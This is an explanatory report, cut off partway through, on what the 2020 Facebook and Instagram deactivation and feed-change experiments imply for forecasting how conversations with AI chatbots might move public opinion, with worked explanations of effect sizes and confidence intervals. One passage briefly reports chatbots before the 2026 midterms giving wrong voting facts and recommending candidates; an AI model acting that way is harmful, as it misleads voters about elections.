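# What the 2020 social media experiments imply for forecasting opinion change by AI

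## The forecasting question and the terms needed to read the evidence

Conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions in ordinary language, including questions about politics. Nobody has yet measured what years of such conversations do to public opinion, but social scientists have run large experiments on social media, an earlier technology that raised similar worries. Around the US presidential election of November 2020, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, paid some users to stay off the two platforms and altered what other users saw there. Political attitudes hardly changed. People often cite studies of YouTube as showing the same thing, though later experiments on X (formerly Twitter) did find shifts in attitudes.

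The forecasting question is how far average opinion will move if politics comes up in billions of conversations with AI systems, and whether the 2020 social media experiments help to predict that.

"Billions" is a rough but defensible figure. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, found political content in 3.9% of 4.3 million publicly released conversations, and cites OpenAI's count of 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week in July 2025. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, which analyzes usage data from April and May 2026, gives a lower share of about half a percent of US conversations with Claude. Half a percent of 18 billion is 90 million messages a week, or nearly 5 billion a year, while 3.9% would be about 36 billion a year. These estimates combine data from different products and populations, and one conversation usually holds several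 messages, so they give an order of magnitude at best. The user base has also grown since 2025, and OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports more than 1 billion users. Most of the political conversations in Zu's data were practical requests for information or help with a document, and very few look like attempts at persuasion.

Forecasters draw on the social media record partly because people have similar fears about social media and AI. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) starts from the charges that social media polarizes voters, misinforms them and sways elections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) starts from "widespread fears" that AI will gain unprecedented influence over what people believe. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers.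 Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) gave concrete examples just before the 2026 US midterms, describing chatbots that got voting facts wrong and recommended candidates.

The trials were also large. Allcott and colleagues had 19,857 people in their Facebook sample, more than ten times as many as in any earlier experiment of this kind that they knew of. The effects were small enough to be reassuring. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) quoted an outside observer's finding that changes to people's feeds had not reduced polarization. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, went further and said there was "little evidence" that key features of the platforms alone cause harmful polarization. The journal *Science*, which had published three of the first four papers, objected to that reading.

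Fears about social media were followed by findings of near-zero effects, so perhaps fears about chatbots will be too. The comparison can also support the opposite conclusion. In the Free Systems analysis, a former adviser to Facebook recalls executives there pointing out that politics made up only about 6% of what users saw. Critics answered that a small share of an enormous amount of content can still shape elections, and the former adviser thinks the same answer applies to AI.

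### The 2020 project

The US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study grew out of the 2016 election, which left researchers with many questions and no data to answer them, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*. Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023) reports that Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the outside team and picked 15 more academics. Meta paid for the research and its staff co-wrote the papers, but the outside academics took no money from the company. The lead academics had the final say over the analysis plan and the text, and Meta could not block a result from publication. The team also preregistered its analyses, meaning it filed a dated plan naming the outcomes and calculations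 before it had the data. The plan for the deactivation trial was dated 22 September 2020. Preregistration stops researchers from trying twenty outcomes and reporting only the one that came out as they hoped.

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the project's independent observer and sat in on some 350 online meetings. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he reaffirmed that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy and that the arrangement was "independence by permission". Meta could refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds, and the academics never held the raw data on individual users. They could test a chronological feed, for example, but Meta would not let them design and test a new feature. Meta's researchers also recommended first finishing the papers they expected to show the smallest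 effects, though Wagner notes that those papers were also the quickest to analyze.

None of this is a good reason to distrust the published numbers, but they cover only the changes Meta was willing to make, in one country, during one campaign. The mixed authorship has continued. In a July 2026 commentary republished by the University of Technology Sydney, Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation on these platforms, noted that the project's newest paper has 30 authors, 12 of whom are current or former Meta employees. Rizoiu also pointed out how far the platforms have changed. For example, Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, so one of the interventions the project tested is no longer possible there.

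### Reading an effect size

The project's evidence on attitudes comes from two experimental designs. In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay randomly chosen users to stop using a platform for a set time. In a feed-change experiment, users stay on the platform while researchers randomly change which posts they see or the order of those posts. Much of the YouTube literature instead uses audit studies, which measure exposure by recording what a recommendation system shows to real or automated accounts, but do not measure opinion.

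**Random assignment** is what lets an experiment speak of causes. Take 1,000 volunteers, 400 of them strong partisans. If they could choose, the strong partisans might refuse to leave Facebook, and the people who left would look more moderate from the first day. Now draw 270 names by lot. The draw will contain about 108 strong partisans, give or take a dozen or so, which is the same 40% as among the 730 who stay. The two groups start out alike in everything else too, including traits nobody thought to measure, so a later gap between them comes from the treatment or from the luck of the draw. (Allcott and colleagues used this split: 27% of participants got the long deactivation, 73% served as the control group.)

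**Standard deviation (SD)** measures how far answers in a sample typically fall from their mean. Suppose four people rate a policy from 0 to 100 and answer 25, 25, 75 and 75. The mean is 50 and each answer is 25 points from it, so the SD is 25. In general, the SD is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Researchers use it as a common unit for measures with different scales, such as a quiz score, a warmth rating and an index of eight opinions.

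Most AI persuasion studies report points instead. A point is one step on a 0–100 attitude scale. The papers often write "percentage points", which invites a misreading: a shift of 10 points means that average agreement went from, say, 50 to 60, and does not mean that a tenth of the public changed sides. To convert, divide the shift by the SD of the answers:

effect in SD = shift in points ÷ SD of the scale in points

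On a scale from 0 to 100 with an SD of 25, a shift of 10 points is 0.4 SD. An SD of 25 is a reasonable working figure. Answers spread evenly across the scale would have an SD of about 29, and the maximum, with half the sample at each end, is 50. The conversion depends on the sample, because a more divided public has a larger SD, which makes the same shift in points smaller in SD.

| Effect in SD | Points if the SD is 20 | Points if the SD is 25 | Points if the SD is 30 |
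|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.10 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.40 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 12.0 |

**A confidence interval** is the range of effect sizes compatible with the data. The usual 95% interval comes from a procedure that would catch the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. For a plain comparison of two groups with *n* people in each, it stretches on either side of the estimate by about

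1.96 × SD × √(2/*n*)

If a trial has 1,000 people per group, an SD of 25 and a measured difference of 3 points, the margin is 2.2 points and the interval runs from 0.8 to 5.2. Because the interval excludes zero, the researchers would report an effect, but acknowledge that it might be less than 1 point or more than 5.

The same formula shows the difference between **"no effect found" and "effects above this size ruled out"**, which newspaper summaries often confuse. Two trials might both measure a difference of exactly zero. If one has 100 people per group, its margin is 6.9 points, so there could easily be a real effect of 5 points. If the other has 10,000 per group, its margin is 0.7 points, so it rules out effects larger than that and is the only one of much use to a forecaster.

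The 2020 results mostly resemble those of the larger trial. For several outcomes, Allcott and colleagues could rule out effects larger than 0.04 SD in either direction, which would be one point on an opinion scale with an SD of 25. Even an effect that small may not be negligible. They cite an estimate that affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other, has grown in the United States by an average of 0.021 SD a year since 1978. On that measure, 0.04 SD would be about two years of growth.

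The forecasting question concerns a directional shift, which is a movement of average opinion towards one side, but many of the headline outcomes from 2020 measure polarization, which is a gap between the parties. These outcomes are affective polarization and issue polarization, the latter being how far people's policy opinions line up with their own party's side. A directional shift can leave the gap unchanged. Suppose Democrats rate a policy at 70 on average and Republicans rate it at 30. If something moves everyone up by 5 points, the averages become 75 and 35, and the gap is still 40. A study that tracked only the gap would report no effect, with a very narrow confidence interval.

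### Three quantities a forecaster might want

A forecaster could want to know the effect of one exposure on one person, the effect of months of use on one person, or the effect on a society in which everyone is exposed. Much confusion comes from comparing results from different kinds of studies as though they measured the same effect.

The AI persuasion experiments measure the effect of **one exposure**. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had UK adults rate their agreement with political statements, talk with an AI model instructed to argue for a set position, and then rate the statements again. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Opinion moved by roughly 9 points on average compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. If researchers question the same people again later, this design can also measure persistence, the share of the immediate effect that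 remains. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did this after five to ten months in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* and found that about 14% of the effect remained.

Deactivation and feed-change experiments come closest to measuring the effect of **months of use**. They compare people who use a platform as usual with people who go without it, or without part of its feed, for between five weeks and three months. The comparison captures the effect of everything the second group missed during that period, but not the lasting effects of earlier use. Someone who joined Facebook in 2010 and left for five weeks in 2020 may well have kept every opinion formed in between.

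Little is known about how the effects of repeated conversations with AI accumulate. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues list this as a question for future work, and results from single conversations do not settle it. Suppose a conversation moves someone by 10 points and 40% of any effect survives each month. If the effects of monthly conversations add up, the total just after each one climbs towards 10 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or nearly 17 points. If later conversations only repeat arguments that the person has already absorbed, the total never exceeds 10. Telling such cases apart by experiment is hard. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) studied partisan articles and video clips in *Dynamic Persuasion* and concluded that a trial would need an unrealistic number of respondents to detect accumulation over several doses.

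Estimating the effect on **a society in which everyone is exposed** starts with multiplying reach, the share of a population that has a given kind of exposure in a given period, by the average change in opinion among those people. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that the number of people exposed usually matters more than the strength of the message, because popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content but is rarely tens of times more persuasive. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 US adults in October 2026, reported in *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), chatbots had a reach of 8% as a source on that year's elections. If chatbots moved all of those people 5 points in the same direction, the national average would move by 0.4 points. If chatbots moved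 half of them 5 points one way and the other half 5 points the opposite way, the national average would not change.

Multiplication leaves out equilibrium effects, the responses by media, politicians and friends that appear only when a whole population is exposed. Campaigns carry on as before when one person quits Facebook, but if everyone quit, they would have to advertise elsewhere, and news outlets might cover different stories. Allcott and colleagues name this as a limit of their design, and it applies to any experiment that treats scattered individuals, including the experiments with AI conversations. Natural experiments, which compare whole places or periods that differ in their access to a technology, can pick up some of these responses, but they control less well for everything else that differed.

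No study directly measures the society-wide effect of AI conversation, so forecasters have to use results from other settings. Each such result adds transfer uncertainty, the extra doubt that comes from using a result from one setting to predict another, and the published confidence intervals do not include it. The interval of ±0.04 SD is for the effect of five weeks without Facebook or Instagram on Americans who agreed to leave for money in the autumn of 2020. Forecasters have to judge how much wider to make it for a chatbot in 2026, and that judgment depends a good deal on what happened in the experiments.

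## Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

Allcott and colleagues ran two deactivation experiments in parallel, one on Facebook and one on Instagram, in the weeks before the US election of 3 November 2020.

Recruitment began on 31 August, when Meta started placing invitations in the feeds of a random sample of adult US users. On Facebook, 10.6 million people received one and 673,388 clicked on it. Of those, 52,821 agreed to take part and said they would give up the platform for money. The researchers limited the final sample to the 19,857 who completed the first survey, whose answers could be linked to platform data, and who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day. On Instagram, 2.6 million invitations led to 15,585 participants.

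A lottery then put 27% of each sample in the deactivation group, which would get $150 for staying off the platform for six weeks. The control group would get $25 for staying off for one week. Meta switched off everyone's accounts on 23 and 24 September, restored the control group's on 30 September, and restored the rest on 4 November, the day after the election. Both groups were away in the first week, so the trial compares five weeks without the platform to five weeks with it.

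Paying the control group to leave for a week gave both groups the same experience of signing up, losing access and earning money. Otherwise, people in the deactivation group might have dropped out at a different rate from the control group, or guessed what the researchers were looking for and answered accordingly. Making the control group larger than the deactivation group gave more precision per dollar, because one six-week participant cost as much as six one-week participants.

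### Adjusting for people who logged back in

Participants could return to the platform at any time. Those who did lost their payment, but the researchers still asked them to complete the surveys, which ran from 4 to 18 November and again in December. Before the trial, about 90% of participants used their platform on a given day. During the five weeks, the control group went back to nearly that level, while daily use in the deactivation group was typically 15 to 20%.

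Dropping these people from the analysis would have brought back the self-selection that the lottery was meant to prevent, so Allcott and colleagues compared everyone by the group the lottery had assigned them to, whatever they did afterwards. The difference between the groups is called the **intent-to-treat effect**. It understates the effect of actually leaving because it counts some people who kept using the platforms as having left.

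The second step scales the difference up. Each participant gets a compliance score:

D = (average use in the control group − own use) ÷ average use in the control group

"Use" here means the share of days on which the person saw at least five pieces of content. Each person's score for reduced use is 1 if they never logged in, about 0.8 if they logged in on six of the 35 days, and 0 if their use matched the control group's average. The lottery raised the average score by about 0.83, so the effect of leaving completely is roughly the intent-to-treat effect divided by 0.83. A raw difference of 0.025 SD between the groups becomes 0.030 SD. The confidence interval widens by the same factor, so the correction does not make weak evidence look stronger.

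Economists call this method instrumental variables. It assumes that the lottery changed people's attitudes only by changing how much they used the platform, and not, for instance, by giving them an extra $125. The estimate also applies only to people whom $150 was enough to keep off the platform.

### What changed and what stayed the same

The researchers named eight main outcomes in advance. The table gives the effect of deactivation on each, so a negative number means people without the platform scored lower. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

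| Outcome | Leaving Facebook | Leaving Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Affective polarization | −0.031 SD (−0.062 to just under 0) | −0.030 SD (−0.064 to 0.003) |
| Issue polarization | effects beyond ±0.04 SD ruled out | effects beyond ±0.04 SD ruled out |
| Perceived legitimacy of the election | effects beyond ±0.04 SD ruled out | effects beyond ±0.04 SD ruled out |
| Trump favorability | −0.013 SD (−0.030 to 0.005) | close to 0 (−0.014 to 0.021) |
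| Political knowledge | −0.033 SD (−0.069 to 0.003) | about 0.01 SD (−0.028 to 0.050) |
| Political participation | −0.167 SD | −0.090 SD |
| Turnout | effects beyond about ±1.6 percentage points ruled out | effects beyond about ±1.6 percentage points ruled out |
| Trump vote (scale from −1 to 1) | −0.026 (−0.046 to −0.005) | about 0.01 (−0.012 to 0.034) |

Eight outcomes on two platforms make 16 tests. If the tests were independent and neither platform affected anything, there would still be a better than even chance that at least one test would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck. The researchers had therefore committed to counting a result as significant only if its *Q* value, which corrects for the number of tests, was below 0.05. Participation was the only main outcome that met this standard.

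Affective polarization is therefore a null result, but a less clear one than issue polarization or legitimacy. The Facebook interval barely excludes zero before the correction (*Q* was 0.189 after it), and its far end is 0.062 SD, or about three years of the long-run growth in US affective polarization. Summarizing the trial as having "found no effect on polarization" obscures the difference between an effect that is probably tiny and one that might be modest.

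The participation score counted six activities, such as attending a protest, giving money to a candidate or talking about politics. Most of the drop came from people posting less about politics and signing fewer petitions online. Some of that drop is close to automatic, since a person who has left Facebook cannot post there.

The knowledge index combines two effects that partly cancel, because Facebook apparently gave its users both more news and more misinformation. People off Facebook got 0.098 SD worse at telling real recent events from plausible made-up ones. For example, they were less likely to know that agents had foiled a militia's plot to kidnap the governor of Michigan, or that Amy Coney Barrett had joined the Supreme Court. This loss is a bit under a fifth of the gap between participants with and without a college degree. They also seem to have got 0.042 SD better at recognizing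 misinformation, although that estimate did not pass the corrected threshold. Their belief in three false claims fell: that Hunter Biden's laptop proved his father took bribes, that voters or officials had cast millions of fraudulent ballots, and that Joe Biden was a pedophile.

Leaving also improved how people felt. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same trials, reports that an index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 SD among people who left Facebook and by 0.041 SD among those who left Instagram. These effects are also small, but the trials could detect them. Given these effects and the loss of news knowledge, it is hard to argue that political attitudes stayed the same because the treatment changed nothing in people's lives.

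### The Trump vote estimate

Trump favorability and the Trump vote are the most interesting outcomes for forecasting where average opinion will go, because they measure movement towards one side. The interval for Facebook's effect on favorability excludes effects larger than 0.030 SD. The vote estimate is harder to dismiss, because it narrowly missed the preregistered significance threshold, with a *Q* of 0.076.

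The vote variable is 1 for people who said they had voted for Trump, −1 for people who said they had voted for Biden, and 0 for everyone else. A participant who switches from Trump to Biden lowers the total by 2, and a Trump voter who stays home lowers it by 1. An average drop of 0.026 is equivalent to 13 in every 1,000 participants switching, or 26 in every 1,000 staying home instead of voting for Trump. The paper gives these figures as 1.3% and 2.6% of Trump voters, but on this scale they have to be shares of all participants. The interval runs from about 3 to 23 switchers per 1,000.

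The estimate is 1.16 percentage points of the vote for the two main candidates, which would change the margin between them by about 2.3 points. Biden carried Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin in 2020 by less than one percentage point each, so the effect could decide an election if it held for all voters. Allcott and colleagues agree that it would matter in a close race, but warn against extending it to people unlike their participants. The estimate also doesn't show whether the effect was intended. Trump's campaign may have used Facebook better than Biden's, or ordinary posts on the platform may have favored Trump on balance.

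Several other estimates point in the same direction, though none is significant. People who left Facebook liked Trump slightly less, took slightly fewer pro-Republican positions and voted slightly less often for Republicans in state races. Leaving Facebook increased issue polarization among strong Democrats and seems to have reduced it among strong Republicans. This is what we would expect if both groups had moved towards the Democratic side, and these opposite changes would largely cancel out in the average. Votes could also still change, since about 20% of the control group reported a different vote from the one they had planned in September.

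The main reason to doubt the estimated effect on the vote is that it is too large relative to the changes in other outcomes. In the control group, a difference of 1 SD in Trump favorability goes with a difference of 0.6 on the vote scale. Leaving Facebook lowered favorability by 0.013 SD, so the vote should have fallen by about 0.013 × 0.6 = 0.008, less than a third of the estimated 0.026. Even the largest drop within the favorability interval would imply a fall of only 0.018. If there is a real effect, it is probably smaller than 0.026. An effect of 0.008 would mean that four people per 1,000 switched their vote, too few for this trial to detect despite its size.

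### Where the freed time went

People who stop using Facebook do something else with the time, so the trial measures the combined effect of both changes. Among the subset of participants who let the researchers track their phones, the control group spent about 43 minutes a day in the Facebook app. Those who left Facebook spent about 8 more minutes a day on other social apps, such as YouTube, Twitter and Snapchat, 2 more on Instagram and 1 more in news apps, which together account for around a quarter of the 43 minutes. The rest went to other apps and to activities the researchers could not see. People who left Instagram had less time to fill, about 16 minutes a day, and shifted more than half of it to other apps, nearly all of them social.

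On average, people paid to leave Facebook or Instagram did not turn to other news sources instead. In both trials, they reported getting political information from other sources about once a week less than the control group, which averaged 26 times a week. They named online outlets and television news less often, perhaps because they had been reaching those outlets through links on the platform. They could still use WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger to discuss politics with friends.

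The estimate is therefore a comparison between Facebook and whatever took its place:

measured effect of leaving = influence of the replacement − influence of Facebook

Suppose that five weeks of Facebook move a user's opinion one point to the right, and that the extra time on YouTube and Twitter that replaces it would move the same person 0.3 points to the right. The measured effect of leaving Facebook would then be 0.7 points to the left. If the replacements were just as influential as Facebook, and in the same direction, the measured effect would be zero, even though every one of these platforms was moving opinion. A result near zero therefore means that Facebook added little to the effect of what people would otherwise have seen, and doesn't show that Facebook has no influence.

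Whether this is a flaw depends on the question. The net figure is useful to someone deciding whether to quit Facebook, because people who quit do something else instead. It is also useful to a forecaster asking how much a technology changes public opinion beyond what existing media would have done. But it doesn't measure how strongly a given stream of content can change people's opinions.

### The 2018 trial and experiments abroad

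In an earlier American trial, reported in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Issue polarization fell by 0.10 SD, more than twice the largest effect the 2020 trial could have missed. Affective polarization fell by 0.06 SD, which was not statistically significant. People spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends, and they knew less about the news.

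The 2020 team suggests that the results may differ because people get political content from many sources during a presidential election, so losing one may matter less, and because the two surveys asked about different issues. Chance may also have contributed. The 2018 researchers randomized 2,897 people, and even with an equal split, the simple formula for comparing two groups would give a margin of error of about ±0.07 SD. The 2018 estimate is thus roughly compatible with a true effect of 0.03 or 0.04 SD, which would also fit the 2020 result. The 2020 sample was several times as large, so its result deserves more weight in estimating the size of the effect, though only for a presidential campaign.

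Leaving Facebook can even worsen attitudes toward other ethnic groups. In July 2019, Ašimović, Nagler and colleagues had people in Bosnia and Herzegovina leave Facebook for the week around the commemoration of the Srebrenica genocide. *Testing the Effects of Facebook Usage in an Ethnically Polarized Setting* (2021) reports that those who left came to think less well of other ethnic groups than those who stayed did, although the researchers had expected the break to improve relations between groups.

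The likely reason is again what replaced Facebook. In analyses they had not planned in advance, Ašimović and colleagues found the effect mostly among people living in ethnically uniform places. Offline, these people would have talked about the war mainly with members of their own group, while on Facebook they could at least come across members of other groups. The trial was small, with 556 people randomized. *Replicating the Effects of Facebook Deactivation in an Ethnically Polarized Setting* (Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker, 2023) repeated the design in Cyprus and did not reproduce the main result. One of the Cypriot samples did show a similar dependence on people's offline networks, which is suggestive but thin evidence for a general rule.

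A French trial came closer to the American result of 2020. In *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024) recruited 2,246 Facebook users before the presidential election of April 2022 and offered about half of them €80 to leave. They measured feelings about political parties, ideological camps and immigrants, and found essentially no effect on the gap between groups in any of the three. Knowledge of political news fell slightly, by 0.07 SD.

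The French null result is less informative than the American one. The researchers designed the trial to detect effects of 0.2 SD, and even after recruiting more people than planned, they had only an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 SD. It is also unclear how many people left. The survey company checked that accounts were inactive, yet only a little over a third of the people assigned to leave said they had not looked at their feed at all. Some may have misread the question as one about their normal habits. Arceneaux and colleagues reported intent-to-treat effects without scaling them up to account for people who stayed, so their figures describe the effect of asking people to leave more than the effect of leaving.

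They also pooled their trial with the earlier ones on Facebook. The combined effect of leaving on polarization is centered on zero, while political knowledge falls by 0.09 SD and well-being rises by 0.05 SD. The trials mostly agree on knowledge and well-being. The polarization figure, however, averages an American trial in which leaving Facebook reduced division with a Bosnian one in which leaving increased it, so Facebook may still have real effects that differ from place to place.

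In much of the world, political rumors travel through private messages more than through feeds. Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, ran an experiment on WhatsApp in Brazil during the three weeks before the 2022 presidential election. Few Brazilians could do without WhatsApp, so the researchers randomly assigned some of their more than 700 participants to turn off automatic downloads of images, videos and audio, and to avoid opening any. These users remembered seeing fewer of the false rumors then circulating, a drop of 0.38 SD. Their ability to tell true stories from false ones did not change on average, and neither did polarization.

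This is useful because it separates two steps that a Facebook trial combines, changing what people see and changing what they think. The treatment clearly reduced what people saw, but their opinions did not change on average. The average hides some variation. People who had been getting political content on WhatsApp several times a day became better at spotting false rumors, while those who rarely got any became worse. The sample was also small, and Tiago Ventura and Joshua Tucker themselves say in their talk *Deactivation Experiments* (2025) that the study had low statistical power.

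*Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections* reports a larger version that the same group ran during the 2024 elections in Brazil, India and South Africa, with 2,220 people in the final sample. For four weeks, participants either avoided multimedia content on WhatsApp or kept their total use to a few minutes a day. They saw less misinformation and fewer uncivil political discussions, but also less political news. They felt better, especially if they spent more time offline, and their political attitudes did not shift.

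*Testing the Casual Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe*, a working paper from December 2025, describes a plan for an even broader trial, in which people in 23 countries would cut their social media use for two weeks. More than 8,000 participants are expected, but so far the trial has only been piloted, with 894 people in three countries. The planned outcomes are news knowledge, exposure to hostility, attitudes between groups and well-being, so even the full results may reveal little about whether policy opinions move towards one side.

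### Objections to paid deactivation

Fewer than two in every thousand people Meta invited on Facebook ended up in the sample. Participants were more liberal and engaged more with civic content than Facebook users in general. Allcott and colleagues weighted the answers so that the sample matched US users on race, party, education and account activity. Weighting cannot correct for unmeasured traits, such as how much a person depends on Facebook for company or political argument. The sample also excludes people who would not leave for $150.

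The researchers reply that earlier trials were just as selective, and enrollment rates support this. Both the 2018 trial and the Bosnian one enrolled about 0.15% of the people who saw their advertisements. The researchers also found that most of the imbalance arose when people decided whether to respond to the invitation, and that the request to give up the platform added little. This suggests that the money distorted the sample less than one might fear, but it does not show that the people who ignored the invitation would have reacted as the participants did.

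Heavier users may react more. Leaving Facebook had a larger effect on participation and on the perceived legitimacy of the election among participants with above-median use, which suggests that the platform was undermining these users' trust in the election. Effects on the other main outcomes did not differ by level of use. Undecided voters, whom a campaign would most like to reach, did not react noticeably differently from other participants.

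The most important political outcomes were self-reported, because no official record exists of how an individual voted or how warmly they feel towards Republicans. People may misremember what they did or give the answer that sounds best. Where records existed, the researchers used them, matching participants to state voting files and public lists of campaign donations. The effect on turnout was close to zero in both the voting files and the survey.

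All participants knew they were in an experiment that paid them to stay off the platforms. The control group's paid week was meant to even this out. The researchers cite earlier work in which participants' guesses about a study's purpose had little influence on their answers, but acknowledge that they cannot rule out such an influence in their own experiment.

Differences in who answered the final survey could also have biased the results. In the Facebook experiment, 91% of the deactivation group answered, compared with 89% of the control group. The gap is small but statistically significant, so the researchers also calculated the effects in the worst case, where the extra respondents were as unrepresentative as possible. The effects on participation and on the Trump vote held up, which makes the vote estimate more credible.

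The timing of responses mattered more than the missing answers. The deactivation group tended to fill in the survey earlier, and in the two weeks after election day, Republicans' trust in the election was falling quickly while Democrats' was rising. The apparent increase in Republicans' trust from leaving either platform disappeared once the researchers accounted for the date of each response.

Autumn 2020 was an unusual time to test whether one source of political information matters, because participants were hearing about the election almost four times a day from sources other than their platform, and Meta was running temporary emergency measures on its feeds. Allcott and colleagues limit their claims accordingly. They think the results should inform expectations about the last weeks of major national elections, but say they do not know what would have happened in another year or outside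 an election period.

The other trials do little to fill this gap, because nearly all of them also took place just before a vote, when the expense is easiest to justify. The Bosnian trial coincided with a week of national mourning instead. Researchers have therefore tested deactivation mainly when people were already thinking about politics and had plenty of other information. The effect could be larger or smaller for an issue that few people have thought about, in a year without an election, because people would have less information from other sources to offset a platform's influence, but the platform would also carry less political content.

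A five-week break cannot reveal the lasting effects of earlier use, or any equilibrium effects. Allcott and colleagues conclude that if Facebook does add to polarization, the effect is either small or takes longer than five weeks to build up. After the payments ended, people who had left Facebook continued to spend 23% less time there than the control group. By the December survey, the two groups had been using the platform differently for at least ten weeks, but they still did not differ significantly in affective polarization, trust in the election or views of Trump.

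## Changing what people saw on Facebook and Instagram in 2020

A deactivation experiment removes everything on a platform at once, from election news to family photos. If attitudes stay the same, the content may have no effect, or its effects may cancel out. The 2020 project therefore also ran feed-change experiments, each altering one feature of what people saw. Reports on three of these experiments came out in July 2023, and on two more in 2026.

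The participants were again volunteers who knew that their feed might change, but not how. People who don't know what the researchers changed are less likely to adjust their survey answers to suit it. This is an advantage over deactivation, where everybody knows whether they are still on Facebook.

| Change to the feed | Participants | Duration | Effect on exposure | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
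| Newest posts first | about 23,000 on Facebook, 21,000 on Instagram | 3 months | untrustworthy share of the Facebook feed about 69% higher | none significant |
| No reshared posts | about 23,000 on Facebook | 3 months | much less political news | none significant |
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | 3 months | like-minded share 36.2% instead of 53.7% | effects beyond ±0.12 SD ruled out |
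| No political ads | 36,906 on Facebook, 25,925 on Instagram | 6 weeks | no political ads, instead of 23 a week on Facebook and 6 on Instagram | effects above 0.043 SD ruled out (0.024 SD for Trump favorability) |
| Fewer posts from untrustworthy sources | nearly 16,000 | 3 months | about 70% less such content | none measurable |

Three rows have no bound in the last column. The first two trials were about as large as the one on like-minded sources, so their intervals are probably about as wide. The trial on untrustworthy sources had about a third fewer people, which would make its intervals about a fifth wider.

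### Newest posts first, and no reshares

Facebook and Instagram normally rank posts by predicting what each user will respond to, and critics have long blamed this ranking for spreading anger and falsehoods. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) switched the ranking off for a random set of users from 24 September to 23 December 2020 and showed them the newest posts first. These users spent substantially less time on both platforms. On Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts, and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. On both platforms they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources.

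On Facebook, untrustworthy posts made up a 40.9% smaller share of the feed with the usual ranking than in chronological order, so their share was 1 ÷ (1 − 0.409) = 1.69 times as high in the chronological feed. But people with the chronological feed spent less time scrolling, so the number of untrustworthy posts they saw probably rose by less than 69%.

Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023) reported no significant change in participants' issue polarization, affective polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes. Guess summarized the findings as "limited evidence" of any effect on people's politics off the platform.

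A weakness of this trial is that it changed several things at once. Seeing fewer insults and more moderate voices might soften someone's views, while seeing more politics and more misinformation might harden them. If the two effects were equal, the surveys would show no change. The trial is therefore a good test of Facebook's ranking as a whole against one particular substitute, but it is poorly suited to measuring the effect of any single change.

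*Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News* (2023) reports a second, narrower trial by Guess and colleagues, who removed all reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds for three months. Resharing spreads a post beyond its author's followers, and R Street Institute's *How Much Do Re-shares on Social Media Change Beliefs or Opinions?* describes the usual worry that this lets harmful or false material go viral. Without reshares, people saw substantially less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources. They clicked and reacted less overall, and they clicked on fewer partisan news stories.

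The participants also knew less about the news. The drop was clear among them, but it is less certain that it would hold for all Facebook users. It resembles the loss of news knowledge among people who left Facebook altogether. It is also useful evidence that the surveys could detect a real change. Polarization and individual political attitudes did not change significantly.

### Fewer posts from like-minded sources

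The echo chamber hypothesis is that people who hear mostly from their own side become more extreme. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) began by measuring how much of what users saw came from like-minded sources. Facebook's internal classifier scores each user from 0 (left-leaning) to 1 (right-leaning). The researchers gave each page and group the average score of its audience, then counted a source as liberal at 0.4 or below and conservative at 0.6 or above. On this measure, the median US user got 50.4% of their content from like-minded sources and 14.7% from the other side.

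About a fifth of Facebook's 231 million monthly users in the United States, or nearly 48 million people, got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources. That is many people, but a smaller share of users than the phrase "echo chamber" suggests.

The trial then moved posts from like-minded sources down the feed, as far as the researchers could without leaving some people with almost nothing to read. On a typical day, someone in the control group saw 267 pieces of content, including 143 from like-minded sources, while someone in the treatment group saw 255, including 92 from like-minded sources. The trial demoted everything these sources posted, such as a liberal friend's recipes as well as that friend's views on immigration. Nyhan and colleagues chose to include nonpolitical posts because they can still signal which political side a person belongs to.

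The share of content from like-minded sources fell by 17.5 percentage points. Less than half of that space went to opposing sources, whose share rose by 7.2 points, while the share from sources with no clear leaning rose by 10.3 points. Uncivil posts fell from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw, and posts from sources that had repeatedly spread misinformation fell from 0.76% to 0.55%.

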